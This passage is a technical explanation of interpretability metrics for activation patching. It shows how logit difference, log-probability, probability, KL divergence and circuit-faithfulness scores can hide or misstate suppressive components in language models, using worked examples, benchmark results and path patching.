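A patched run produces a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the experimenter has to reduce those logits to one number. That number can hide a suppressive component completely. Suppose the correct token, its rival and a third token have logits of 4, 2 and 3 with a component in place, and 6, 4 and 3 without it. The logit difference between the correct token and its rival is 2 in both cases, so by this measure the component has no effect. But if these are the only three tokens, the component lowers the correct token's probability from 0.84 to 0.67.

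The component lowers the logits of the correct token and its rival by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change. The third token's probability rises from 0.04 to 0.24. This could matter in the indirect object task, where GPT-2 small may sometimes score a third word above both names. A component that caused such errors could have almost no effect on the logit difference.

### Which token moved

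The next table extends the example. Each row describes a different invented component, and without it the logits are always 6, 4 and 3.

| What the component does | Logits with it (correct, rival, third) | Effect on logit difference | Effect on correct token's logit | Effect on its log-probability | Effect on its probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers correct and rival by 2 | 4, 2, 3 | 0 | −2 | −0.24 | −0.18 |
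| Raises third by 2 | 6, 4, 5 | 0 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.18 |
| Lowers correct by 2 | 4, 4, 3 | −2 | −2 | −0.69 | −0.42 |
| Raises rival by 2 | 6, 6, 3 | −2 | 0 | −0.55 | −0.36 |
| Raises correct by 2 | 8, 4, 3 | +2 | +2 | +0.15 | +0.13 |
| Lowers rival by 2 | 6, 2, 3 | +2 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.09 |

Promoting the answer and suppressing the rival both give an effect of +2 on the logit difference, while suppressing the answer and promoting the rival both give −2. Only a component that suppresses the answer inhibits it in the usual sense.

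Oskin's preprint *Through the Looking Glass* (September 2026) tested how often models choose between two tokens by suppressing one of them. For each model, he took a hundred pairs of positions in ordinary text that shared their last four tokens but led to different confident predictions, so the token that won at one position lost at the other. In at least 95 per cent of pairs, the losing token still received a net upward push, and it lost because the winner received a larger one. Removing eight of the winner's strongest promoters changed the prediction in 30 to 72 per cent of pairs, while removing eight of the loser's suppressors made the loser the prediction in only 8 to 26 per cent. Oskin reports that removing those suppressors would do as much for any other token.

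A negative effect on the logit difference could come equally from suppression of the answer or promotion of the rival, so we shouldn't assume that it comes from suppression. This doesn't rule out dedicated suppressors. McDougall and colleagues have detailed evidence that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small is one.

### Damage that looks like an effect

Heimersheim and Nanda warn of another false reading, in which the logit difference rises only because the patch has damaged the model. In the corrupted run, the rival token usually has the higher logit. Damage that makes the output more even across all tokens can therefore shrink the rival's lead and raise the logit difference.

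Suppose that in the Louvre run "Rome" has a logit of 1 and "Paris" has a logit of 5, a difference of −4. If inserting some component's clean output halves every logit, the difference becomes −2. Denoising then gives the component an effect of +2, a quarter of the gap between the two runs, even though the patch carried no information about the Colosseum.

The sign of this false effect depends on which token the model favours in the run that the experimenter edits. If the model favours the right answer by 4 in the clean run, the same damage reduces its lead to 2, and noising also gives an effect of +2. Damage can make a component look supportive in both patching directions. But if the model gets a clean prompt wrong, with a difference of −1, the damage changes the difference to −0.5. The effect is −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5, and the component looks suppressive. An experimenter who looks for suppressors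 among a model's mistakes is therefore especially likely to mistake damage for suppression.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two answers' logits or log-probabilities separately. If a denoising patch raises the difference between the answers without raising the correct token's log-probability, it has not restored the answer. As a further check, Oskin divides the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average absolute change in all the other logits. This ratio was 5.5 when he removed the 64 components that contributed most to a prediction, but only 2.7 when he removed 64 components chosen by activation size.

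### The case for the logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, and Zhang and Nanda also recommend it. One reason is that it is nearly linear in the components' outputs. Apart from the final normalisation, it measures how far the residual stream extends in one fixed direction, and each component contributes its own amount along that direction. For example, if John is the repeated name, a component that always subtracts 1 from John's logit raises the logit difference between Mary and John by 1, whatever the other components write. Its effect on Mary's probability depends on that probability's starting value. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

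The other reason is that the logit difference cancels any change shared by both names, which is what caused the trouble at the start of this section. A head that raises or lowers the logits of all names equally doesn't affect the choice between Mary and John, so an experimenter studying that choice wants to exclude it. The logit difference is the right metric for finding what makes the model predict Mary over John, but a poor one for finding what stops it from predicting Mary.

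The normalisation may be only a minor obstacle when measuring direct effects. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* compared two ways of measuring a component's direct effect on the scores of candidate years. One multiplied the component's output by the unembedding and ignored the normalisation. The other patched the direct path from the component to the output, so that the normalisation could change. The results differed in size but were otherwise essentially identical. This 2023 comparison used one small model, and Oskin's later results, described below, show that normalisation matters much more when an experimenter removes components outright and reads a single logit.

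Some models add another nonlinearity. Gemma-2 passes each final logit $o$ through $30\tanh(o/30)$, which keeps it between −30 and 30. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that, halfway between the two states they patched between, the raw logits of the two answers typically had a magnitude of about 42. At that magnitude, changing a raw logit by 1 changes the capped value by only about 0.22.

The cap also allows a component that shifts both logits equally to change the difference between them. Suppose the correct token has a raw logit of 32 and its rival 26 with a component in place, and 42 and 36 without it. The component lowers both logits by 10, so the raw difference is 6 either way. After the cap, the difference is 2.66 with the component and 1.55 without it, so the component has an effect of +1.1 and appears to support the correct token. Taking the difference before the cap avoids this, but that difference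 does not correspond to the probabilities the model uses.

### Log-probability

The log-probability of the correct token depends on the whole vocabulary, so it shows an effect of −0.24 for the component in the opening example. General damage to the model is also less likely to raise this log-probability, because a more even output distribution usually gives the correct token a lower probability.

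However, it cannot distinguish raising the answer's logit from lowering its competitors' logits. In the first two rows of the table, one component lowers both candidates' logits by 2 and the other raises the third token's logit by 2. The resulting probabilities are the same, because adding 2 to every logit changes no probability, so no metric based only on probabilities can distinguish the two components. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the two operations probably involve different mechanisms, so an experimenter may want to track them separately.

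Distinguishing a component that lowers both candidate tokens from one that raises some other token requires the logits themselves and a convention for where zero lies. A common convention is to subtract the average logit over the whole vocabulary. Because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, changing one or two logits hardly moves this average. After the subtraction, the candidates' logits still fall if the component lowers them, and are almost unchanged if it raises another token.

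Log-probability also saturates. Once the model is nearly certain of the answer, the log-probability is close to its maximum of 0 and can hardly rise further, however much the logit grows. Heimersheim and Nanda plot an example for GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", in which the log-probability levels off after layer 17. Removing a suppressor from a confident run may therefore barely change the metric.

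The log-probability of the correct token minus that of the rival equals their logit difference, because both log-probabilities contain the same normalising term, which cancels. A reader given both log-probabilities can therefore calculate the logit difference.

### The floor under a probability

Probability has a more serious problem with suppressors, because it cannot go below zero. In denoising, the effect is the correct token's probability in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If the corrupted run gives that token a probability of 0.03, no component can have an effect below −0.03.

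Zhang and Nanda encountered this limit with the negative name mover heads. When they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the original answer had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run. Their two-standard-deviation rule detected a suppressor only if its effect was −0.027 or lower, so it had to lower the probability to about 0.003. Head 10.7 met this threshold, but head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022 and was missed. When they used Gaussian noise instead, the original answer had a probability of 0.13, which could fall further, and both heads were detected.

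They then used three unrelated names as the corruption. The original answer's probability fell to 0.0005. The probability metric detected neither head, while the logit difference still detected both. They conclude that probability must miss suppressors whenever the corruption brings the original answer's probability close to zero, so they advise against using it as a metric.

A fixed push shows how much the starting point matters. Suppose a head lowers the correct token's logit by 1 and changes nothing else.

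| Probability without the head | Probability with the head | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| 0.03 | 0.011 | −0.019 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0002 | −0.0003 |

Noising also has a limit, at the upper end, because removing a suppressor can raise the correct token's probability to 1 at most. If the clean run gives the answer a probability of 0.95, no component can have an effect below −0.05. An experimenter who still uses probability should therefore state the starting probability, since it determines the largest suppression the experiment could have found.

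### KL divergence and accuracy

KL divergence covers the whole output, which is useful when the experimenter has no particular rival in mind. But its sign does not separate suppressors from helpful components. In the opening example, removing the component raises the correct token's probability from 0.67 to 0.84. Removing a different component, one that adds 1.45 to the correct token's logit, lowers it from 0.67 to 0.32. Both removals give a KL divergence of 0.25 from the original output.

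Heimersheim and Nanda explain why this property is appealing for judging a whole circuit, where suppressors and helpful components can offset each other in a signed score. However, KL divergence also counts changes in the probabilities of tokens unrelated to the task.

Changes in accuracy and rank have a sign, but these metrics change only when a token moves past a competitor. They also have a ceiling. GPT-2 small already ranks Mary above John on 99.3 per cent of sentences, so removing a suppressor could raise that share by at most 0.7 percentage points. Heimersheim and Nanda consider these metrics better suited to confirming a finished circuit than to searching for one.

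A threshold metric and a continuous one can give different impressions of the same intervention. One experiment in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* took the average change that a negation produces in the model's state and subtracted it. Qwen3.5-9B then went back to its original answer in 11.6 per cent of cases, up from 1.1 per cent. But the log-probability gap between the two answers moved by only 0.5 per cent of its normal range, which was within the margin of error. Large shifts in a minority of cases and small opposite shifts in the rest could produce both results.

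### Raw logits and the final normalisation

The correct token's logit seems the most direct measure of whether a component inhibits that token, but it can also change because a patch moves all the logits at once. Removing components usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and every logit grows in magnitude. Oskin describes the result as a shift applied to the whole vocabulary, unrelated to the token under study.

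Strictly, the division rescales the logits, but this resembles a shift when they all lie far from zero on the same side. Suppose the correct token has a logit of −78 and its rival −80, and we remove a component that writes towards neither but makes up 5 per cent of the stream's spread. The logits become about −82.1 and −84.2. Measured by the correct token's raw logit, the component's effect is −78 − (−82.1) = +4.1, which looks strongly supportive. Measured by the logit difference, it is 2 − 2.1 = −0.1, which is very slightly suppressive. The logit difference removes most of the problem but not all, because rescaling also widens the gap between the two tokens.

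Oskin measured how often the choice of output quantity changes the sign of an effect. He removed the *k* components that contributed most to a predicted token, for several values of *k*. He then compared the change in the token's raw logit with the change in its margin, which he defines as its logit minus that of its strongest competitor. The table gives the share of cases in which the two changes had opposite signs.

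| Model | Typical logit of the predicted token | Disagreement at the median *k* | Disagreement at the worst *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's baseline | 12.3 | 3% | 17% |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | −77.8 | 39% | 45% |
| OLMo-2 (1 billion) | 5.3 | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 23.6 | 5% | 17% |

The baseline is a model that Oskin trained with the GPT-2 small architecture, so the architecture alone does not explain GPT-2's high rate. GPT-2's very negative logits probably contribute, for the reason in the example above, but OLMo-2 has small logits and also has a high rate. With raw logits, the median drop in GPT-2 and OLMo-2 sometimes became smaller as Oskin removed more components, as if further removals had repaired the model, but this never happened with the margin.

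These rates come from removing groups of strong contributors. The rate for a single head could be higher or lower, because one head changes the normalisation less but also has a smaller effect. Still, on GPT-2, where much of the evidence on suppression comes from, the sign of a raw logit change is weak evidence by itself. Subtracting the vocabulary average from each logit removes any shift that all tokens share, but it does not remove the rescaling.

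Oskin's margin also differs from an ordinary logit difference because the competitor can change between runs. In the opening example, the strongest competitor is the third token when the component is present and the rival when it is absent. The margin is 4 − 3 = 1 with the component and 6 − 4 = 2 without it, so the effect is −1. The margin therefore shows the suppression that the fixed pair of tokens did not, but the experimenter has to record which competitor was used in each run.

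### Two answers measured separately

The negation study shows how scoring each answer separately can add information. Its prompts include "What is not the capital of Spain?", where the original answer is "Madrid" and the model might offer "Paris" as an alternative. The researchers edited the run on the negated question and recorded the change in each answer's log-probability, summed over all its tokens. The figures below are averages in nats (natural-log units) for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, on 1,540 prompt pairs where the model had given a suitable alternative.

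| Change made to the negated run | Original answer | Alternative answer | Alternative's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give five heads their outputs from the question without "not" | +3.44 | −2.34 | −5.77 |
| Give 256 neurons their activations from that question | +4.05 | −2.47 | −6.52 |
| Do both | +4.94 | −4.55 | −9.49 |
| Double the change that negation makes to the 256 neurons | −8.26 | −1.06 | +7.20 |

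The first three rows show changes after a noising patch, so the components' own effects have the opposite sign. Relative to their values without negation, the five heads lower the original answer by 3.44 and raise the alternative by 2.34. The heads therefore account for the change in the lead both by inhibiting the original answer and by promoting the alternative. A reader could not tell from the lead alone whether the heads suppressed "Madrid", promoted "Paris" or did both.

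Doubling the neurons' changes increases the alternative's lead by 7.20 but lowers the alternative's log-probability by 1.06, a loss of about 65 per cent of its probability. The lead grows only because the original answer falls much further. The paper notes that a stronger relative preference need not mean a higher probability. The lost probability must have gone to other answers, as in the opening example, but the two scores cannot show whether those were suitable alternatives or nonsense.

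Scoring the two answers separately also complicates the paper's account of head 8 in layer 25. The researchers describe this head as supporting a whole category of answers, such as all cities, because its output favours many members of the category when they translate it directly into token scores. But removing the head raised the original answer's score by 1.47 nats and lowered the alternative's by 0.49. If the head only supported the category, removing it should have lowered both. Its total effect therefore includes suppressing the original answer, perhaps through later components. A direct reading of the head's output would not reveal this suppression.

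The token that gains may also differ from the one the model eventually gives. In one example, negation changed another head's output so that it pushed against variants of the original answer, "Red", and favoured words related to black, while the model's actual alternative was "Blue". An experimenter who measured only "Blue" minus "Red" would have seen the head help "Blue" win, but not that it was promoting black.

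### Reporting each token's score

Computing an extra metric takes almost no additional compute once the patched run is finished. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping a table with one row per patch and one column per metric. For a claim about inhibition, the table should include at least the logit difference, the correct token's log-probability, and the logits of the correct token and its rival, each minus the mean logit over the vocabulary. It should also list the most likely token other than these two in each run, so that readers can spot a third token like the one in the opening example.

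The two logits narrow down what an effect on the difference means:

| Component's effect on the correct token | Effect on the rival | Effect on the logit difference | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | None | Negative | Suppresses the answer |
| None | Positive | Negative | Promotes the rival |
| Negative | Equally negative | None | Suppresses both |
| Negative | More negative | Positive | Suppresses both, the rival more |

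The experimenter should fill in these columns for each prompt before averaging. Otherwise, a component that suppresses the answer on half the prompts and promotes the rival on the other half would appear to do a little of both on every prompt.

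## Measuring groups of components whose effects cancel

Suppose eight components produce a model's logit difference of 3 between the right answer and its rival. Six promoters add 1 each and two suppressors subtract 1.5 each, so the total is 6 − 3 = 3. Assume for now that the contributions add linearly and that ablating a component sets its contribution to zero. An experimenter who ablates all eight together measures an effect of 3, but can't tell from it that the promoters add 6 and the suppressors subtract 3.

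The same problem arises when researchers test a circuit, a subset of components or connections that is supposed to account for a behaviour. They keep the circuit, ablate everything else and measure how much of the metric remains.

| Components kept | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 3 | 1 |
| Six promoters | 6 | 2 |
| Three promoters | 3 | 1 |
| Two suppressors | −3 | −1 |
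| None | 0 | 0 |

The circuit with three promoters looks perfect, although it leaves out half the promoters and both suppressors.

### Faithfulness above 1

The last column applies the earlier normalisation to a whole circuit. If $m$ is the metric, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with every component ablated, then

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

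When the denominator is positive, $f$ exceeds 1 exactly when the circuit scores higher than the full model. Restoring the excluded components to their actual values would then lower the metric, so as a group they have a negative patching effect relative to the values that replaced them. In the example, restoring the two suppressors alongside the six promoters lowers the metric from 6 to 3.

A score of 1 is harder to interpret. Ablating the circuit and keeping the rest doesn't provide new information when contributions are additive, because the faithfulness scores of a circuit and its complement then always sum to 1. A complete circuit should leave nothing when ablated, but so does the three-promoter circuit, because the remaining three promoters and two suppressors sum to 0.

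Testing several prompts helps if the suppressors vary in strength. Suppose they contribute −1, −3 and −5 on three prompts while the promoters always contribute 6. The model's logit differences are 5, 3 and 1, and the three-promoter circuit gives 3 every time. Both average 3, so a score based on averages is still 1. The mismatch shows up only in the scores for individual prompts, which are 0.6, 1 and 3.

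The replacement value also changes the score. Suppose the suppressors contribute −3 on every prompt, while the promoters contribute 2 in total on average. Under mean ablation, the suppressors still lower the score by 3 when the circuit excludes them, so the empty circuit scores 2 − 3 = −1. The full model still scores 3. The six promoters then have a faithfulness of 1 instead of 2, and the three promoters have 0.5 instead of 1. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found that the scores of published circuits also depend strongly on the choice of ablation.

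### Rewarding performance or matching the model

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, distinguishes two ways researchers have used faithfulness. Some use it to test whether a circuit performs the task well, and others to test whether it contains every component that affects the task, including those that make performance worse. A circuit made only of promoters fails the second test because it omits the components that make performance worse, even though it suits the first.

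KL divergence from the full model's output is a natural metric for the second purpose, because it doesn't give a circuit a better score for outperforming the model. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* uses it in a search that tests removing connections one at a time and discards each one whose removal raises the divergence by less than a set threshold.

But KL divergence weights promoters and suppressors differently. If the right answer and its rival are the only two tokens, raising the right answer's lead from 3 to 6 gives a KL divergence of 0.10, while lowering it from 3 to 0 gives 0.50. A search with a fixed threshold can therefore discard suppressors of a confident answer more readily than equally strong promoters. And on a single prompt, the three-promoter circuit has a KL divergence of exactly 0.

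Mueller and colleagues instead split faithfulness into two scores, one for each purpose. Each score covers circuits of many sizes, where $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a proportion $k$ of the model's edges:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. A circuit that doubles the model's logit difference raises CPR but adds as much to CMD as a circuit that recovers none of it.

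In practice the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them, and joins the points with straight lines. This gives the half-size circuit about 40 per cent of the weight in each score and the full model 25 per cent. The circuits with at most 5 per cent of the edges together get only about 7 per cent. This weighting explains why random circuits in GPT-2 small score 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD, which are the scores of a method that recovers nothing until it includes the entire model.

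Circuits can outperform the full model by a wide margin. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) reports a CPR of about 2.5 for GPT-2 small and 5.6 for Gemma-2 on the indirect object task, using a standard greedy search that works backwards from the output. Because the full model has a faithfulness of 1 by definition, the smaller circuits must have an average faithfulness of about 3 in GPT-2 and 7 in Gemma-2. The edges left out of those circuits must therefore be strongly suppressive as a group, relative to their values on the corrupted prompt.

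The figures depend on how researchers build the circuits. Mueller and colleagues report best CPR scores of 2.30 and 3.20. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, list 1.89 and 3.01 for an entry by Nikankin's team that combined several selection methods. All four scores are still well above 1.

The training objective also affects whether a circuit overshoots. One method in the benchmark learns which edges to keep by minimising KL divergence from the full model, with a penalty on circuit size. On GPT-2 it has a CPR of 0.97 and a CMD of 0.03, so its circuits closely match the model's performance without exceeding it. Patching every edge exactly and keeping those with the highest signed effects gives the CPR of 2.30. A reader comparing only CPR scores would rank the second method far higher, even if the aim was to explain the model.

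Neither score can confirm that a circuit contains the right edges, since a circuit can match the model by accident. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained a small model to perform the indirect object task with a known circuit, and tested how well each method's scores separated the circuit's edges from the others. A perfect method gets 1 on this test, and scoring the edges at random gave 0.44. Exact edge patching got only 0.28, although it had one of the best CMD scores on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons for its uneven results across models. They ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

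### Choosing positive and negative edges

Most methods score every edge and select the top ones. Mueller and colleagues select by signed score when they measure CPR and by absolute value when they measure CMD. Selecting by absolute value can capture strong suppressors, which are part of how the model works, but Nikankin and colleagues observe that it can also pick too many negative edges and make the circuit less faithful.

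The table illustrates this with the eight components from the start of this section, giving the logit difference of the best circuit of each size under three selection rules.

| Components in circuit | Largest absolute value first | Most positive first | At least three quarters positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −3 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
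| 6 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average distance from the full model's 3 | 3.19 | 1.31 | 0.88 |

Selecting by absolute value adds both suppressors to the circuit first, before there is anything for them to suppress. That ordering is ideal for finding suppressors, but it gives the worst match to the model. A poor CMD can therefore mean that a method found the suppressors but added them too early. Reading the signed scores directly is a better way to find suppressors than comparing CMD.

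The last column uses the positive-negative ratio proposed by Nikankin and colleagues. For a circuit of $k$ edges and a chosen ratio $p$, they first take the $pk$ edges with the highest positive scores, then fill the remaining places with the remaining edges whose scores are largest in absolute value. The ratio sets a minimum share of positive edges, so strong suppressors can still be included.

On the validation data, using their ratio alone improved CMD for three of the six combinations of model and task and worsened it for the other three. For GPT-2 on the indirect object task, it nearly halved CMD, from 0.041 to 0.022. On the test data, they combined the ratio with a different search algorithm, which improved CMD slightly for four of the six combinations but worsened it for Gemma-2 on the indirect object task, from 0.066 to 0.076. They also had to choose the ratio separately for each model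 and task. The rule is a reasonable correction for CMD, but a ratio tuned to improve a score can't be used to measure how much suppression a model contains.

Selecting by absolute value is also less harmful in practice than in the example. With exact edge patching on GPT-2, it gives a CMD of only 0.02. Part of the reason may be that CMD gives little weight to small circuits. A circuit with 1 per cent of the edges could recover nothing and still add less than 0.01 to the score. Researchers often study circuits of about that size, so they should look at the faithfulness curve as well as the CMD.

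All of these rules also depend on accurate scores, and a score can be near zero because two effects cancel inside a component. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) describe such a case in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. Suppose an attention head gives half its attention to each of two positions that carry the same information. Raising the attention score of one position takes weight from the other, so the gain and the loss cancel and the gradient is zero. Lowering both scores together would shift attention to other positions and change the output. They modify the gradient to approximate this joint change. Without such a correction, a promoting or suppressing edge can drop out of the ranking before anyone looks at its sign.

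### Counting components by net or total contribution

In a preprint, Oskin measured how much components' effects cancel in ordinary predictions. For each predicted token, he added up the direct contributions to its logit from every MLP neuron and every attention channel (a single dimension of a head's output). In the median of eighteen models, the contributions against the token added up to seven times the net contribution, so a net contribution of +1 would consist of about +8 and −7.

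This makes the number of components "behind" a prediction depend heavily on the definition. Oskin counted how many components it takes to reach 90 per cent of a total, starting from the largest, and used three different totals. For the eight components in the example, the counts work out as follows:

- 90 per cent of the net contribution is 2.7, which takes three promoters.
- 90 per cent of the positive contributions is 5.4, which takes all six promoters.
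- 90 per cent of the absolute contributions is 8.1, which takes all eight components.

The model that Oskin trained himself has 46,080 components, and its median counts over 115 predictions were 53, 11,974 and 23,971. The model, predictions and individual contributions were the same for all three counts.

He argues that the net is the right total, because the thousands of opposing contributions mostly reflect general upkeep of the residual stream. In support, he found that a fixed linear map applied to a layer's input accounts for 74 per cent of what the layer adds. Removing the components with the largest net contributions also changes predictions far more often than removing the same number at random. Removing the top 64 components had a less specific effect on the predicted token when he ranked them by absolute contribution (a ratio of 3.2 on the damage check described earlier) than when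 he ranked them by signed contribution (5.5). The absolute ranking includes strong suppressors, and removing those can raise the token's logit.

These tests show that the 53 components matter, but they don't rule out effects from the others. A set can reach 90 per cent of the net effect because the contributions outside it cancel, as they do for the three-promoter circuit. The set of 53 is a useful description of where the net effect comes from, but it leaves out some components that affect the prediction, including the suppressors, which are excluded by construction.

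The size of the opposing sum also depends on the reference value. Oskin measures each contribution relative to zero, so a component that writes the same vector at every position counts in full. In his own model, this constant output makes up about three quarters of both the positive and the negative contributions. The share is half in GPT-2 and a quarter in the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models he tested. Measuring contributions relative to each component's mean would therefore greatly reduce the opposition in his model but leave most of it in the Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 models.

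### Keeping only the circuit

Oskin also tested his circuits with two ablations. He first removed each circuit from the intact model and checked whether the predicted token changed. Then he kept only the circuit, replaced everything else, and checked whether the prediction stayed the same.

| Replacement value | Prediction changes when the circuit is removed | Prediction survives when only the circuit is kept |
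|---|---|---|
| Zero | 81% | 33% |
| Mean | 74% | 5% |
| Resampled | 75% | 3% |

The replacement value hardly matters when Oskin removes the circuit, because he changes only a few components, but it matters a great deal when he keeps only the circuit and replaces nearly everything else. He attributes the higher survival rate under zero ablation to cancellation. Zeroing the rest of the model also removes most of the effects that lower the predicted token's logit, so that logit can end up higher than in the intact model. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of those effects.

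The explanation fits Oskin's measurements, but there may be other causes. Replacing almost the whole model with averages or values from other prompts also puts it in a very unfamiliar state. In three of the four models where he tried this, keeping more components sometimes preserved the prediction less often. Oskin attributes this to the unfamiliar state, but adding suppressors to a circuit could also cause it, just as going from the six promoters to all eight components lowers the logit difference from 6 to 3.

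A dedicated search found much smaller sets that reproduce the prediction. With everything else at that position set to zero, a median of eight components was enough. Eight random components never reproduced the prediction, and the eight with the largest contributions did so in 7 per cent of cases. To check that the result did not depend on zeroing, Oskin ran a different search, which needed a median of 16 components when he zeroed the rest and 18 when he replaced the rest with the output of the fixed linear maps. This is good evidence that small sets can produce the right token.

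The test checks only whether the circuit and the full model have the same top token. A circuit with no suppressors of that token can pass, because leaving them out makes it easier for the token to rank first. Passing is therefore not evidence that the model works without suppression. To find out whether suppressors are missing, an experimenter needs to compare the token's lead in the circuit with its lead in the full model.

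### A search for circuits that suppress a rival

If thousands of components push against a token, some of them might form a circuit that specifically rules that token out. Oskin looked for such circuits and found none. He used the pairs of positions described earlier, in which the token that wins at one position loses at the other. If the model had a special mechanism for ruling out the losing token, the push against it should differ from the push against tokens that nobody would expect the model to rule out.

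He compared the losing token with a competitor drawn from the model's fifty most likely tokens and with a random token from the vocabulary. He also shuffled the signs of the losing token's own contributions to see how concentrated the negative side would be by chance.

| Model | Negative ÷ positive, losing token | Negative ÷ positive, competitor | Negative ÷ positive, random token | Components holding 90% of the negative side | Same, with signs shuffled |
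|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained by Oskin | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.02 | 26% | 26% |
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 24% | 23% |
| Gemma-3 (1 billion) | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) | 0.91 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 20% | 20% |

The losing token faces about the same relative opposition as any other plausible candidate, and slightly less than a random token. The opposition is no more concentrated than expected by chance. In GPT-2, removing the eight components that pushed hardest against the losing token raised its logit by 1.6, while removing the eight that pushed hardest against the competitor raised the competitor's logit by 1.8. No single component stood out as switching on to suppress the token where it lost.

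Oskin repeated the comparison after subtracting each component's constant output and using mean ablation, and reached the same conclusions. The correction did matter for one unusual training run of his own model, in which four attention channels wrote large constants at every position. Subtracting the constants reduced the share of pairs with a negative net push on the token from 39 per cent to 3 per cent. Almost all of the run's apparent suppression relative to zero was therefore output that did not depend on the prompt.

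A large opposing sum is therefore evidence of inhibition only if it is larger or more concentrated than the opposing sum for a comparable token.

This result may be compatible with the negative name mover heads in GPT-2 small, one of the models Oskin tested, because his search could miss heads like these. It examines single channels, and each head in GPT-2 has 64 of them, so an effect that is clear for a whole head may be weak in every channel. He also sampled ordinary text and reports medians over a hundred pairs, but head 10.7 suppresses words that have already appeared in the text, and the losing token in a pair may not have appeared there.

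The search also covers only direct contributions to the output, so it would attribute almost no effect to the S-inhibition heads, which suppress the wrong name through the name movers.

Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found that the negative name movers change one name's lead over another, which a component that lowered every token equally would not do. An experimenter can run a similar check on a newly suspected suppressor by measuring its effect on several other plausible tokens in the same patched run. If it lowers all of them about as much as it lowers the right answer, it is probably part of the background that Oskin describes.

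## Checking how later components react to the patch

When an experimenter patches a component, every later component receives a changed input and may change its own output. The measured effect therefore combines what the patched component wrote with how the later components reacted.

Suppose the reference value is zero and contributions to the logit difference add linearly. An early component, the promoter, adds 3 in favor of the right answer. A later component, the suppressor, reads the residual stream and subtracts half of what the promoter wrote, so the logit difference is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

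| What the experimenter removes | Promoter writes | Suppressor writes | Logit difference | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 | |
| Promoter, with the suppressor held at its old output | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | +3 |
| Promoter, with the suppressor free to react | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Suppressor | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1.5 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |

The promoter's direct effect is 3 and its total effect is 1.5. The difference of −1.5 is its indirect effect, which runs through the suppressor. Nothing comes after the suppressor, so its direct and total effects are both −1.5.

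The two total effects add up to 0, yet removing both components lowers the metric by 1.5. Adding up single ablations would therefore suggest that the pair contributes nothing. The sum counts the suppressor's −1.5 twice, once as its own effect and once inside the promoter's total effect. This double counting is a case of the interaction term described in the section on choosing which run to edit. The direct effects add up correctly, to 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

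If the promoter writes +3 and the suppressor responds by writing $-3s$, the promoter's total effect is $3(1-s)$. At $s = 1$ the total effect is zero, so ablating the promoter shows no effect. At $s = 4/3$ the suppressor writes −4 and the logit difference is −1. Removing the promoter then raises the difference to 0, so its total effect is −1. This makes the promoter look suppressive, even though it writes in favour of the answer. The model would do better on this prompt without the promoter, but only because the suppressor subtracts more than the promoter adds.

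When direct and indirect effects have opposite signs, statisticians call it suppression or inconsistent mediation, which MacKinnon, Krull and Lockwood analysed in 2000. *Self-development inquiry (SDi) scale*, a psychological study, reports a direct association of +0.21 between emotional organisation and physical disharmony and an indirect one of −0.07, for a total of +0.14. An experimenter with a neural network can block one path and rerun the model, instead of inferring the paths from correlations as survey researchers must.

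### Path patching

Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced for the indirect object task, changes one component's output along chosen paths and leaves its other paths unchanged. This component is called the sender, and the receiver is either a later component or the model's output.

1. The experimenter runs the clean prompt and the reference prompt, and stores the components' outputs.
2. The experimenter runs the clean prompt again with the sender's output from the reference run. The other attention heads stay at their stored clean outputs, so they cannot react.
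3. If the receiver is the model's output, the experimenter reads the logits from this run. If the receiver is a later head, the experimenter records the input it would have received, inserts that input into a fresh clean run and lets everything after the head recompute.

In the worked example, patching the path from the promoter to the output gives an effect of +3. Patching only the path from the promoter to the suppressor turns off the suppressor but keeps the promoter's direct contribution to the output. The logit difference rises from 1.5 to 3, so this path has an effect of −1.5. The promoter therefore raises the logit difference directly and lowers it through the suppressor, and a single total effect could not show both.

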